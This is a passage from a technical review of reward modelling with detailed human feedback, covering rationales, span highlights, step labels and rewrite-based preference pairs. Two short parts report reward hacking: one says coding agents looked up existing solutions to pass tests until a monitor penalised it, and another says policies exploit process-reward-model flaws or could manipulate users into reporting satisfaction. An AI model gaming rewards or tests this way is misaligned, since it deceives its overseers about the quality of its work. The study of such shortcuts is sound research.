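The training method is probably part of the explanation. The model learned to imitate the justifications word by word. These averaged about 100 words, so nearly all the loss concerned how raters phrased their reasons rather than which response they chose. When judging a new pair, the model also had to rely on an explanation it had just written, which might be wrong.

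The small dataset may have made this worse. Using up to three justifications for each pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, with most of the improvement on Chat-Hard. Wang and colleagues cautioned that a larger dataset, or one with more structured explanations, could change the conclusion.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, reported large gains from reasons. They had no separate reward model. They added the reason to DPO as an extra target for the policy:

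$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi(\text{reason} \mid x,\; y_c \succ y_r)$$

The policy learns to prefer the chosen response and to explain the choice when asked, and γ sets the weight of the explanation. Just and colleagues used up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, with policies of up to eight billion parameters. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed 9,000 pairs to beat the original model in about 60 per cent of comparisons, while 3,000 pairs were enough when training included reasons. The policies trained with reasons also won more than 60 per cent of direct comparisons with the DPO policies, with GPT-4o as the judge.

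But a language model, not a human rater, wrote these reasons. In most experiments, it was the same model that the researchers were training. They gave it each pair with its label, and it generated an explanation of why the chosen response might be better. The explanation could draw only on the pair, the label and what the model had already learned, so the gain can't have come from recovering what a rater had thought.

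The explanations may have helped the model learn a better lesson from each pair. Ordinary DPO produced answers averaging 2,021 characters on the first dataset, even though its chosen responses were shorter than its rejected ones. With reasons, the average fell to 364. The researchers noticed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. General reasons, such as clarity or directness, also worked faster than detailed ones about a particular pair, perhaps because they apply to more prompts. The effect on factual accuracy was small, with gains of 0.8 and 1.6 points on a trivia test.

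The reasons had to match the pairs. When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons among different prompts, the resulting policy won less than 1 per cent of comparisons with the one trained on the correct reasons. A policy trained on reasons that stated the opposite of the truth won 10 per cent. A useless extra target rarely does so much damage, but here the policy learned to write the reasons itself, so bad ones could spoil its answers directly. A developer who adds hurried or mistaken human comments in this way could get a worse policy than one who discards them.

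Other recent reward models write their own critique before giving a score instead of copying a rater's. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such models on human preferences with reinforcement learning. The critique can take any form that leads to an accurate score, so the models don't have to learn a rater's phrasing. The table compares these models with ordinary reward models trained on the same datasets. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are newer and harder tests than RewardBench, and the first four columns are parts of RM-Bench.

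| Dataset and type of reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, score only | 77.6 | 74.1 | 63.7 | 93.8 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, critique first | 69.9 | 91.2 | 73.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, score only | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, critique first | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

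Writing a critique helped on the dataset where imitating human justifications had failed. But all the improvement on RM-Bench came from maths and code, where working through a problem can reveal an error. Chat and safety scores stayed about the same or fell.

The critique-writing models also started from a different language model, which had already been trained to reason before answering. The team had first tried the ordinary Llama model, without success. Much of the gain may therefore come from better reasoning, which would help even if raters had written no reasons. Writing a critique also takes more than 100 times as much computation as producing a score.

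*RLBFF*, another NVIDIA project, made more direct use of what raters wrote. It started with about 40,000 prompts, each with two responses and up to three paragraphs of human feedback on each response. A language model turned the feedback into principles and recorded whether the response satisfied each one. It had to quote the words that supported its reading. The team discarded answers of "partially" and kept a principle only if all the raters who commented on the response had made a similar point. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning.

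The reward model then received a prompt, a response and a principle, and learned to answer "Yes" or "No". Its score was

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

This model ran as fast as an ordinary reward model because it didn't write a critique. The researchers compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences over the same prompts and responses, and with two simpler versions of their own method.

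| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on preference pairs | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes-or-no labels for helpfulness only | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many principles in training, always "accuracy of information" in the test | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many principles in training, one chosen for each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |

This is the strongest result for written human reasons in a reward model, but the bottom two rows show that part of the gain came from information supplied during the test. On JudgeBench, learning many principles was no better than learning helpfulness alone until the researchers also told the model which principle to apply to each part of the benchmark. The Bradley-Terry model received no such information. The principle for logical reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which is an odd match, so benchmark scores may have influenced the choice.

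A developer who knows the purpose can legitimately use this flexibility, and so avoid the problem of fixed weights for aspect scores. The list of principles also comes from what raters chose to mention. The gain was much smaller on PrincipleBench, a third test with separate questions on clarity, relevance, repetition and other qualities. The model with principles scored 91.6 and the Bradley-Terry model 89.5.

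The same project trained a version that reasoned at length before answering "Yes" or "No". Scores rose to 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench, but this version scored only 83.8 on PrincipleBench, below all the ordinary reward models in the comparison. The researchers suspect that models trained to reason about maths and code give too much weight to correctness.

Three reward models from other teams, RewardAnything, RM-R1 and R3, judge responses against a rubric of written criteria. They scored 83 to 85 on RM-Bench, well above the Bradley-Terry model, but only 61 to 66 on JudgeBench, where the Bradley-Terry model scored 68.9. Their smaller size may account for some of the shortfall. RewardAnything was also sensitive to the order of the responses. It picked the better response 77.1 per cent of the time when that response came first and 65.1 per cent when it came second. A rubric doesn't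 remove this kind of bias, and testing only on RM-Bench would not have revealed the problem.

### Whether a better score leads to a better policy

Touvron and colleagues assumed that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Later results cast doubt on using reward model accuracy to compare types of feedback. In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model with three reward models. They tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard and WildBench, two sets of demanding user requests on which an AI judge compares or scores the answers.

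| Reward model used | Its RM-Bench score | Its JudgeBench score | Policy on Arena Hard | Policy on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Best model from HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 58.9 |
| Trained on English data | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Trained on multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three trained policies. Of the two new models, it was also less affected by length. Its accuracy fell by 6 points when the wrong answer was made longer, compared with 25 for the English model. RM-Bench rewards this resistance to length, while the AI judges in the policy tests may favor longer answers. The policies were also trained on different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's effect. Still, it shows that a gain of a few points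 on a reward-model benchmark is weak evidence of a better policy.

The only direct comparison of policies found that using preference strength made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies with plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO, which scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with an uncertainty of nearly three points on each score. The scaled version did slightly better than the plain one on two other tests, but on the one with published error estimates, the gap could be due to chance. The choice of training algorithm made a much larger difference. With the same reward model, one reinforcement-learning algorithm scored 58.6 on Arena Hard and another scored 85.0.

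The result for written feedback is more encouraging. *RLBFF* trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, judging each answer by a principle that raters had raised for that prompt. Qwen3-32B's score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 for a policy trained with the Bradley-Terry reward model. The uncertainty was about 1.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

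However, the reward model behind the successful policy also reasoned before answering, and the Bradley-Terry one did not. The eight-point advantage could come from the raters' written reasons, the model's own reasoning, or both. A fairer test would train the second policy with a reward model that also reasons but learns only from the raters' choices.

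## Whether marking the faulty passage improves training

Unlike a rating of the whole response, a span annotation shows which passage is faulty, so a developer can penalize only that passage.

### One false sentence in ten

Suppose a policy writes a ten-sentence answer in which only the fourth sentence is false. The reward model gives the answer a score one point below the policy's usual score. An algorithm without a value model, such as GRPO, then lowers the probability of every token in the answer, including those in the nine true sentences.

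Now suppose the developer subtracts the point at the end of the fourth sentence instead. In reinforcement learning, a token normally gets credit only for rewards that come after it, so the penalty doesn't count against sentences five to ten. It still counts against the first three, unless the algorithm ignores or discounts later rewards.

| Sentences | One reward at the end | Reward after sentence 4, credit for all later rewards | Reward after sentence 4, credit for own sentence only |
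|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (true) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 (false) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 to 10 (true) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

It can be right to assign some of the blame to sentences before the false one. If an answer opens with "There are three reasons" and the model can give only two correct ones, the opening helps cause the false third reason.

Over many answers, the undeserved penalties tend to cancel out. True sentences also turn up in answers without errors, and training makes them more likely again. The cost of the single reward is noise. Suppose each sentence is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *f<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if sentence *i* is false and 0 otherwise. If the final reward is minus the number of false sentences, the two signals from which training can learn about sentence *i* have variances

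$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{10} f_j\Big) = 10\,p(1-p), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(-f_i) = p(1-p)$$

Learning from the total therefore takes about ten times as many answers to reach the same precision. A good value model would remove much of this noise.

For someone who knows that exactly one of an answer's ten sentences is false but has no idea which, a highlight carries log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information, compared with one bit for a perfect choice between two answers. But a reward model that can already recognise the false sentence gains no information from the highlight.

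### Rewards for marked errors in long answers

The best-known early result in favour of marking errors comes from Wu and colleagues. Their policy answered ambiguous factual questions using passages that came with each question. They first trained T5-large, a small language model from Google, on 1,000 questions with human-written answers. It then answered the remaining 2,853 training questions, and workers marked the errors in one answer to each. The workers looked for three kinds of error:

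- Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which the researchers recorded by sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons).
- False claims or claims that the passages did not support, which they recorded by sentence.
- Missing information, which they recorded for the whole answer because an omission has no location.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The models for relevance and facts gave +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one. The model for completeness gave a single score, and it learned from pairs of answers with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. During reinforcement learning, the reward at token *t* was

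$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *R<sub>k</sub>(x, y, j)* is the score that reward model *k* gives to segment *j*, *w<sub>k</sub>* is that model's weight, and *T<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>* is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so each score is applied at the end of its segment. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researchers set the weight for facts to 0.5, so a true sentence added 0.5 to the reward and a false one subtracted 0.5.

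For comparison, Wu and colleagues also had the same group of workers rank four answers to each question in pairs, and trained a conventional reward model and policy on these preferences. The table shows how the three reward models for errors scored each policy on the test questions.

| Policy | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
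| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Trained on overall preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Trained on marked errors | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These scores are biased towards the last policy, because it was trained to score well on the same three reward models. However, workers who marked errors in 200 test answers also found fewer irrelevant passages and factual errors than with preference training. When they compared the answers for completeness, the policy trained on marked errors won 39 times, lost 19 times and tied 142 times, a gap that chance would produce only about 1 per cent of the time.

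The advantage nearly disappeared when workers judged the answers as a whole. Across 200 examples, they preferred the policy trained on marked errors in 61 (30.5 per cent) and the other policy in 49 (24.5 per cent), and called 90 (45 per cent) ties. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29 per cent of the time. The test was also too small to reliably detect a modest advantage. With only 110 cases that were not ties, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage only if the better policy's true win rate in such cases was at least about 63 per cent.

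The preference policy also learned from a very weak reward model, which agreed with the workers on only 57.2 per cent of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50. The completeness model reached 70.9 per cent on its own pairs. Wu and colleagues took the difference as a sign that judging overall quality is more ambiguous than judging one fault. That may be right, but both reward models started from Longformer-base, a small network by current standards, and learned from fewer than 3,000 questions. A larger network might need far less help to find a false claim.

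Adjusting the weights reintroduced the trade-offs of aspect scores. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 made answers shorter and lowered the share of factual sentences from 81.6 to 76.0 per cent. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the average answer grew by 76 per cent and the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Copying is an easy way to be factual and complete. It also avoids a weakness in the factual reward model, which often misjudged sentences that paraphrased the passages.

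This experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from location. The policy trained on marked errors also had separate scores for three qualities, and most of its labels judged one answer rather than comparing two. Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on another task, in which GPT-2 had to continue web text without becoming toxic. The reward came from Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier. One policy received a score for the finished text. The other received, after each sentence, the change in toxicity that the sentence had caused. If *P* is the classifier's toxicity score and *y*<sub>1:*j*</sub> is the text up to sentence *j*, these changes add up to

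$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[P(y_{1:j-1}) - P(y_{1:j})\big] = P(\text{no text}) - P(y)$$

Apart from a constant, the sentence-level rewards add up to the reward the finished text would earn, so the two policies differed only in when the reward arrived. The original GPT-2 had an average toxicity of 0.192 on a test that scored the most toxic of four samples. A single reward for the whole text lowered this to 0.130, and sentence-level rewards to 0.081. Sentence-level rewards also took fewer training steps and reduced fluency less.

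This is good evidence that putting the reward in the right place helps a policy. But the researchers found the toxic sentences by running the classifier on partial texts, which took more computation but no highlighting or other extra work from people. Toxic wording is also easy to recognise out of context, unlike a wrong date, and the texts were at most 48 tokens long.

### Step labels in mathematics

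Research on mathematical reasoning has produced much more evidence about marking where an error occurs. An *outcome label* records whether the final answer is right, and a *process label* records whether a step toward it is right. A model trained on process labels is usually called a process reward model.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school math problems. They had people find the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, then trained one reward model on these labels and another only on final answers. Each model then chose among 96 solutions to every test problem.

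| Reward model trained on | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Individual steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The differences are small, and the estimates of faulty reasoning are very uncertain because raters often disagreed. There was also far less step data than outcome data. The outcome model learned from 96 solutions to each training problem, around 680,000 in total, while the step model started as a copy of the outcome model and was then trained on only the 1,560 marked solutions.

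The outcome model learned a good deal about steps, even though it was trained on final-answer labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model can recognise a wrong step more easily than it can work out the final answer itself. They warned that this might not hold outside maths, because in maths faulty reasoning seldom leads to a correct answer.

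Even in maths, a model sometimes reaches the correct answer despite faulty reasoning. One model, asked how many face masks a person uses in two days, gave the correct total of 12 after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Rewarding final answers directly makes such solutions more likely. Without a reward model, a policy trained this way had faulty reasoning in 19.8 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 11.4 per cent for a policy that imitated human solutions. Their rates of wrong final answers were almost the same.

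OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit on harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. On 234 recent exam questions in maths and science, the reward model trained on these step labels picked a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for one trained on final answers. The training data also differed. The model trained on final answers learned from about ten times as many solutions, but those labelled step by step were mostly convincing wrong ones, which are more informative.

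To make the comparison fair, Lightman and colleagues used their large step model in place of human raters to label the same solutions in different ways, then trained small reward models on each set of labels. Process labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size. The process labels stopped at the first mistake, so both kinds of label gave the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the process labels added only the location of that mistake. This isolates the value of location better than Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment does.

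The benefit of marking the error makes sense on hard problems, where most solutions contain one. If a model fails a problem 95 per cent of the time, another "incorrect" label provides only 0.07 bits of information. Lightman and colleagues also note that without an answer key, a rater has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong. Recording its location then takes little extra work.

Their comparison still used an artificial rater that produced its verdicts step by step, and such a rater's step scores may be especially easy for a small model to imitate. They also used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions and never trained a policy with them. They attribute the conflict with DeepMind's results to scale, since in their data, too, a little process labelling and a lot of outcome labelling gave about equal results.

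### Step scores without step labels

If an outcome model already learns about steps, a developer may be able to extract that knowledge. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, did so with the reward that DPO uses. A text's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so the reward for a whole response divides into a reward for each step:

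$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* can be a step or a single token. In the rice example, suppose preference training lowers the probability of "two" in "up to two weeks" from 20 to 5 per cent and leaves the probabilities of the other words in response B unchanged. That word then receives all of B's negative reward, although no rater highlighted it.

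The running total *q<sub>t</sub>* up to step *t* also has a meaning:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta} \;\middle|\; y_{\le t}\right]$$

It is an average of the final rewards of the reference model's possible continuations, weighted towards the best ones. This equation follows from algebra alone and holds for any pair of models, so it doesn't guarantee that a step score is right. If training on outcomes has wrongly taught the model to give low scores to sentences with numbers, the step scores will reflect that mistake.

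Yuan and colleagues trained such a model on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, using only automatic checks of the final answers. They compared it with their own version of Math-Shepherd, a method that judges a step by completing the solution from that point several times and checking how often the result is correct. In nine tests of choosing among 4, 16 or 64 solutions, the DPO version picked a correct one 50.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.8 per cent for Math-Shepherd. A variant of the new method that learns from single solutions instead of pairs scored 48.4 per cent. Both variants used less than one thirty-eighth of Math-Shepherd's computation.

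The researchers then continued training the DPO version on step labels. Its average fell from 50.4 to 50.1 per cent, with small gains in some tests and losses in others. This doesn't settle whether location adds anything, because the step labels came from Math-Shepherd, which had derived them from final answers, so they contained no independent judgement of the steps. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because theirs were noisy and their way of training on them may not have been the best.

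Other methods use even rougher estimates of which steps are correct. *FreePRM* (2025) labels every step in a solution correct if the final answer is correct and incorrect otherwise, then lets the model express uncertainty to reduce the effect of the many wrong labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several more ways to obtain step scores without step labels.

In theory, scores for whole answers can also be enough. Suppose each answer combines two of three stock sentences, A, B and C, and a rater scores only the whole answer. If A and B together earn 2 points, A and C earn 1, and B and C earn 1, then A and B must be worth one point each and C nothing, even though the rater never marked C. If B and C always appear together, the scores reveal only their combined value, but their separate values don't matter for a policy that also uses them only together.

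Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They fit step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then ask how far the estimated value of a new policy, *Ĵ*(π), can be from its true value, *J*(π). With high probability, and up to a constant, the error is at most

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

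*H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of scored answers, |𝓡| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. *C* measures how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data, as the largest ratio, over all steps and situations, between how often the two policies take the same step in the same situation.

*C* can be much smaller than the ratio for complete sequences, which a more obvious analysis would use. Suppose the choice at each step doesn't depend on earlier ones, and the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten particular steps. Then *C* is 2, while the ratio for the whole sequence is 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Learning from step labels also requires a small *C*, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are statistically no harder to learn from, apart from factors that depend on *H*. They prove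 a similar result for Bradley-Terry preferences, but with a bound that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

Keeping the error bound constant, however, requires *n* to grow with *H*<sup>3</sup>, so going from one step to ten could take up to 1,000 times as much data. The actual increase may be far smaller, and was tenfold in the ten-sentence example. A more serious problem for chat models is that the advantage of *C* relies on different sequences passing through the same situation, as chess games can reach the same position by different moves. A language model's situation is usually the entire text so far, which no other text shares. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that *C* then becomes essentially the ratio for whole sequences. The guarantee still holds but may be too weak to be informative, and the usual guarantee for step labels weakens in the same way.

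### From maths steps to human highlights

An overall preference is a kind of outcome label and a highlight is a kind of process label, so the maths results suggest that a reward model trained on enough comparisons can find many errors that nobody has highlighted. They also suggest that highlights should help most when data is scarce or nearly every answer contains an error.

Maths has a much better supply of outcome labels, though. A program checked all of the about 264,000 solutions in Yuan and colleagues' data. WebGPT's far smaller set of comparisons took thousands of hours, and its raters often disagreed. Outside maths, Math-Shepherd's method of completing an answer several times from each sentence would require a fresh judgement of every completion. People can't provide that many judgements, and a reward model trained on their choices would add its own errors.

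The link between a step and the outcome is also closer in maths. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) even defines step correctness so that a solution with any incorrect step must end in a wrong answer. Nothing similar holds for chat. A friendly response that gives a false storage time may win the comparison, and the outcome label then rewards the false sentence. A highlight marking that sentence as faulty contradicts the label, so it provides information that collecting more choices would not eventually reveal.

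Uesato and colleagues expected this problem in areas where bad behaviour can improve the outcome, such as manipulating users into reporting that they are satisfied. Alibaba's Qwen Team documents a case in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. An agent earned its reward if its code passed a set of tests. Overall, 60.0 per cent of attempts passed, compared with 72.3 per cent of those in which the agent looked for a copy of the existing solution. Rewarding the outcome would therefore encourage agents to look for existing solutions.

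The team built an automatic monitor that penalised the agent's tokens when it detected such a shortcut. On three benchmarks, the average share of tasks that the agent passed with a shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and the share it passed without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. This shows that it is useful to judge how an agent reached its result, but the team reported no version that penalised the whole attempt, so we can't tell whether the penalty had to fall on particular tokens.

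Two weaknesses of step-level reward models in maths probably do carry over to reward models that predict human highlights. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on a process reward model can learn to exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that such models usually generalise poorly to problems harder than those in the standard datasets. With human highlights, a program also can't check the reward model's verdicts against an answer.

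### Coding agents trained on their users' replies

The Qwen Team also trained directly on human feedback tied to specific turns, without a reward model. Its data came from software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. Their replies often implied a judgment of what the assistant had just done, such as "no, revert it" or a new request that assumed the last result was acceptable. A language model used these replies to label each of the assistant's turns as positive, neutral or negative. It had to quote the words that supported a label and choose "neutral" when in doubt.

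The dataset contains 125,528 conversations. After the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the labels were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive, since engineers complained far more often than they praised. Each marked passage, or span, was the assistant's whole response to one request, so the labels show which response in a conversation was faulty but not which part of it.

The team's loss adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and needs no pairs. For a span *S*, it first computes how much more likely the policy makes the text than the reference model does:

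$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It then subtracts *z*, a running average of this quantity over recent spans, and applies

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S)-z)\big) & \text{if } S \text{ is positive} \\ -\lambda_l\, \sigma\big(-\beta\,(r(S)-z)\big) & \text{if } S \text{ is negative} \end{cases}$$

Minimising this loss makes positive spans more probable and negative ones less probable, and λ<sub>w</sub> and λ<sub>l</sub> set the weight of each kind. On neutral text, the policy learns to imitate the assistant. The loss has a lower limit, unlike the loss for good and bad tokens that a critic of OpenAI's summarisation project proposed in 2020. The team found that β = 0.01 worked best. At that setting, the push to make a negative span less probable has fallen below 3 per cent of its initial strength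 by the time the span's *r(S)* is 500 below the average.

The researchers compared the span loss with two forms of imitation. Ordinary fine-tuning copied every turn, including those that users had rejected. A reweighted version multiplied the loss by 1.2 on positive turns, 1.0 on neutral ones and 0.8 on negative ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, ordinary fine-tuning solved 54.2 per cent of tasks, the reweighted version about 55.2 and the span loss 59.8. On an internal repair benchmark, the span loss raised the score from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent. It also came first on the other three benchmarks, but it beat reweighting by only 0.4 points on the instruction-following test (67.4 against 67.0).

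Negative turns evidently contained a lot worth learning. When the team gave them no weight in the imitation loss, the average on three repair benchmarks fell from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent, and at half weight it fell to 35.1. Only a slight reduction, to 0.8, helped, raising the average to 44.4. A rejected turn may include many sensible actions and one bad one, so a finer label might have preserved more of the good ones. But performance with the span loss kept improving as the team raised the weight on negative spans to 1.0, the highest value tested, so training against rejected turns was useful despite the coarse labels.

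These large gains on realistic tasks are the strongest practical result here for a policy trained on located feedback. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from locating the feedback. Ordinary fine-tuning ignores the verdicts and reweighting barely uses them, so the span loss could have done better simply because it pushes the policy away from bad behaviour. The team also compared the best checkpoint from each method, which can favour a method with more settings to tune.

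A version of KTO with one label for each conversation would help distinguish between the two explanations. The team had the labels to try this, because it had classed conversations as full success, partial success, failure or abandoned, but it reported no such run. The closest comparison was ordinary fine-tuning without the failed and abandoned conversations, which brought no significant gain. That comparison used the conversation labels only to discard data, not to teach the policy what to avoid.

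## Whether detail works better as a correction than as a label

A developer can use a rater's detailed feedback to produce an improved response, then train the policy to prefer the new version to the old one, instead of only penalising the passage the rater marked.

### From a highlight to a new preference pair

In the rice example, this takes four steps:

1. The rater highlights "up to two weeks" in response B and marks it as false.
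2. A language model reads B, the highlight and the reason, and changes the passage to "three to four days". A person could also make the change.
3. The developer stores the new version as the chosen response and the original B as the rejected one.
4. DPO or another standard method trains the policy on this pair.

As with the edited replies in Anthropic's dataset, the label is still binary, and the rater's detailed feedback is in the texts. Nobody has to compare the two versions, because the procedure always marks the rewrite as preferred.

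DPO can use this detail without any change to its loss. Let *u* be the text before the disputed passage, *a* the original wording, *b* the replacement and *v* the text that follows. Write ρ for the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes a text than the reference model does. The gap that DPO tries to widen is then

$$\beta\big[\rho(b \mid x,u) - \rho(a \mid x,u)\big] + \beta\big[\rho(v \mid x,u,b) - \rho(v \mid x,u,a)\big]$$

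The opening *u* cancels exactly. The second bracket is usually small because the reheating tip hardly depends on the storage time. Most of the update therefore applies to the disputed words, whereas training on the ordinary pair of A and B also penalizes the water tip.

If a rewrite is the same length as the original, length also can't explain why the rewrite was preferred. The same is true of any other quality the rewriter leaves unchanged, even one the developer never thought to check. But if the rewriter changes anything beyond the intended correction, the model is trained on that change too.

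Training on nearly identical pairs can make the correction itself less likely, because DPO's loss depends only on how probable one version is relative to the other. Suppose training lowers the probability of the original wording from 20 to 1 per cent and that of the replacement from 10 to 5 per cent. The loss falls because the replacement was half as likely as the original and is now five times as likely. But the policy writes the correct figure less often than before, and 24 percentage points of probability have moved to wordings in neither version. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta guarded against this kind of decline by adding a term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen text probable.

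### An experiment with 1,303 disliked passages

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tested the highlight-and-rewrite procedure most directly, in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. They collected restaurant and shop reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about each document. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote two answers to each question.

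Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better answer. This took them only slightly longer than just choosing the better answer. The dataset covers 277 answers, with 145 liked and 1,303 disliked passages.

The same Llama model then revised its own answers. It received an answer, one annotator's highlights and reasons, and the source document. It revised one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and wrote out the whole answer after each change. An answer with five disliked passages produced a chain of six versions, including the original. If an automatic check found that a step had changed several places, the team discarded the chain and generated a new one.

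CH-Wang and colleagues built preference pairs from these chains in several ways and trained a copy of Llama on each set. Four people made 263 comparisons between the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The table shows the results as Elo ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent of the time. The intervals are 95 per cent ranges for the gap between each model's rating and the best model's.

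| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Distance from best | Elo, automatic judge | Distance from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Imitation of the full rewrites | | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Ordinary pairs of two answers | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edit over original | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
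| Full rewrite over original | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | | 1629 | |

Human judges rated the model trained on all the stepwise edits 169 points above the one trained on ordinary pairs, a win rate of 73 per cent. The interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51 to 81 per cent, so the result supports a lead for stepwise edits, but its size is very uncertain. The human ratings don't establish any difference between stepwise edits, full rewrites and first edits. Full rewrites led ordinary pairs by 147 points, but CH-Wang and colleagues published no interval for that comparison. The automatic judge found clearer differences between the methods, with both full rewrites and stepwise edits far ahead of ordinary pairs.

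Having more pairs made little difference. Training on a sample of 277 stepwise edits worked about as well as training on all 1,303. The sample also did much better with the automatic judge than the 277 first edits did, although each pair in both sets contained a single change. The first edits always dealt with the earliest complaint, so the policy trained on them may have learned little about faults that tend to come later in an answer.

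Unlike the other models, the model trained on ordinary pairs had not learned to imitate the full rewrites before preference training. This disadvantage was probably small, since imitation alone left the ratings almost unchanged (1377 against 1383). Imitation could still have made the later training more effective, and a run with ordinary pairs after imitation would have tested that.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the study did not test having Llama rewrite its answers without highlights. A second attempt with the source document might improve an answer anyway. The instructions also told the model to fix formatting errors at every step, so some of the improvement may not have come from the annotators' complaints. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried replacing the human highlights with feedback from a language model.

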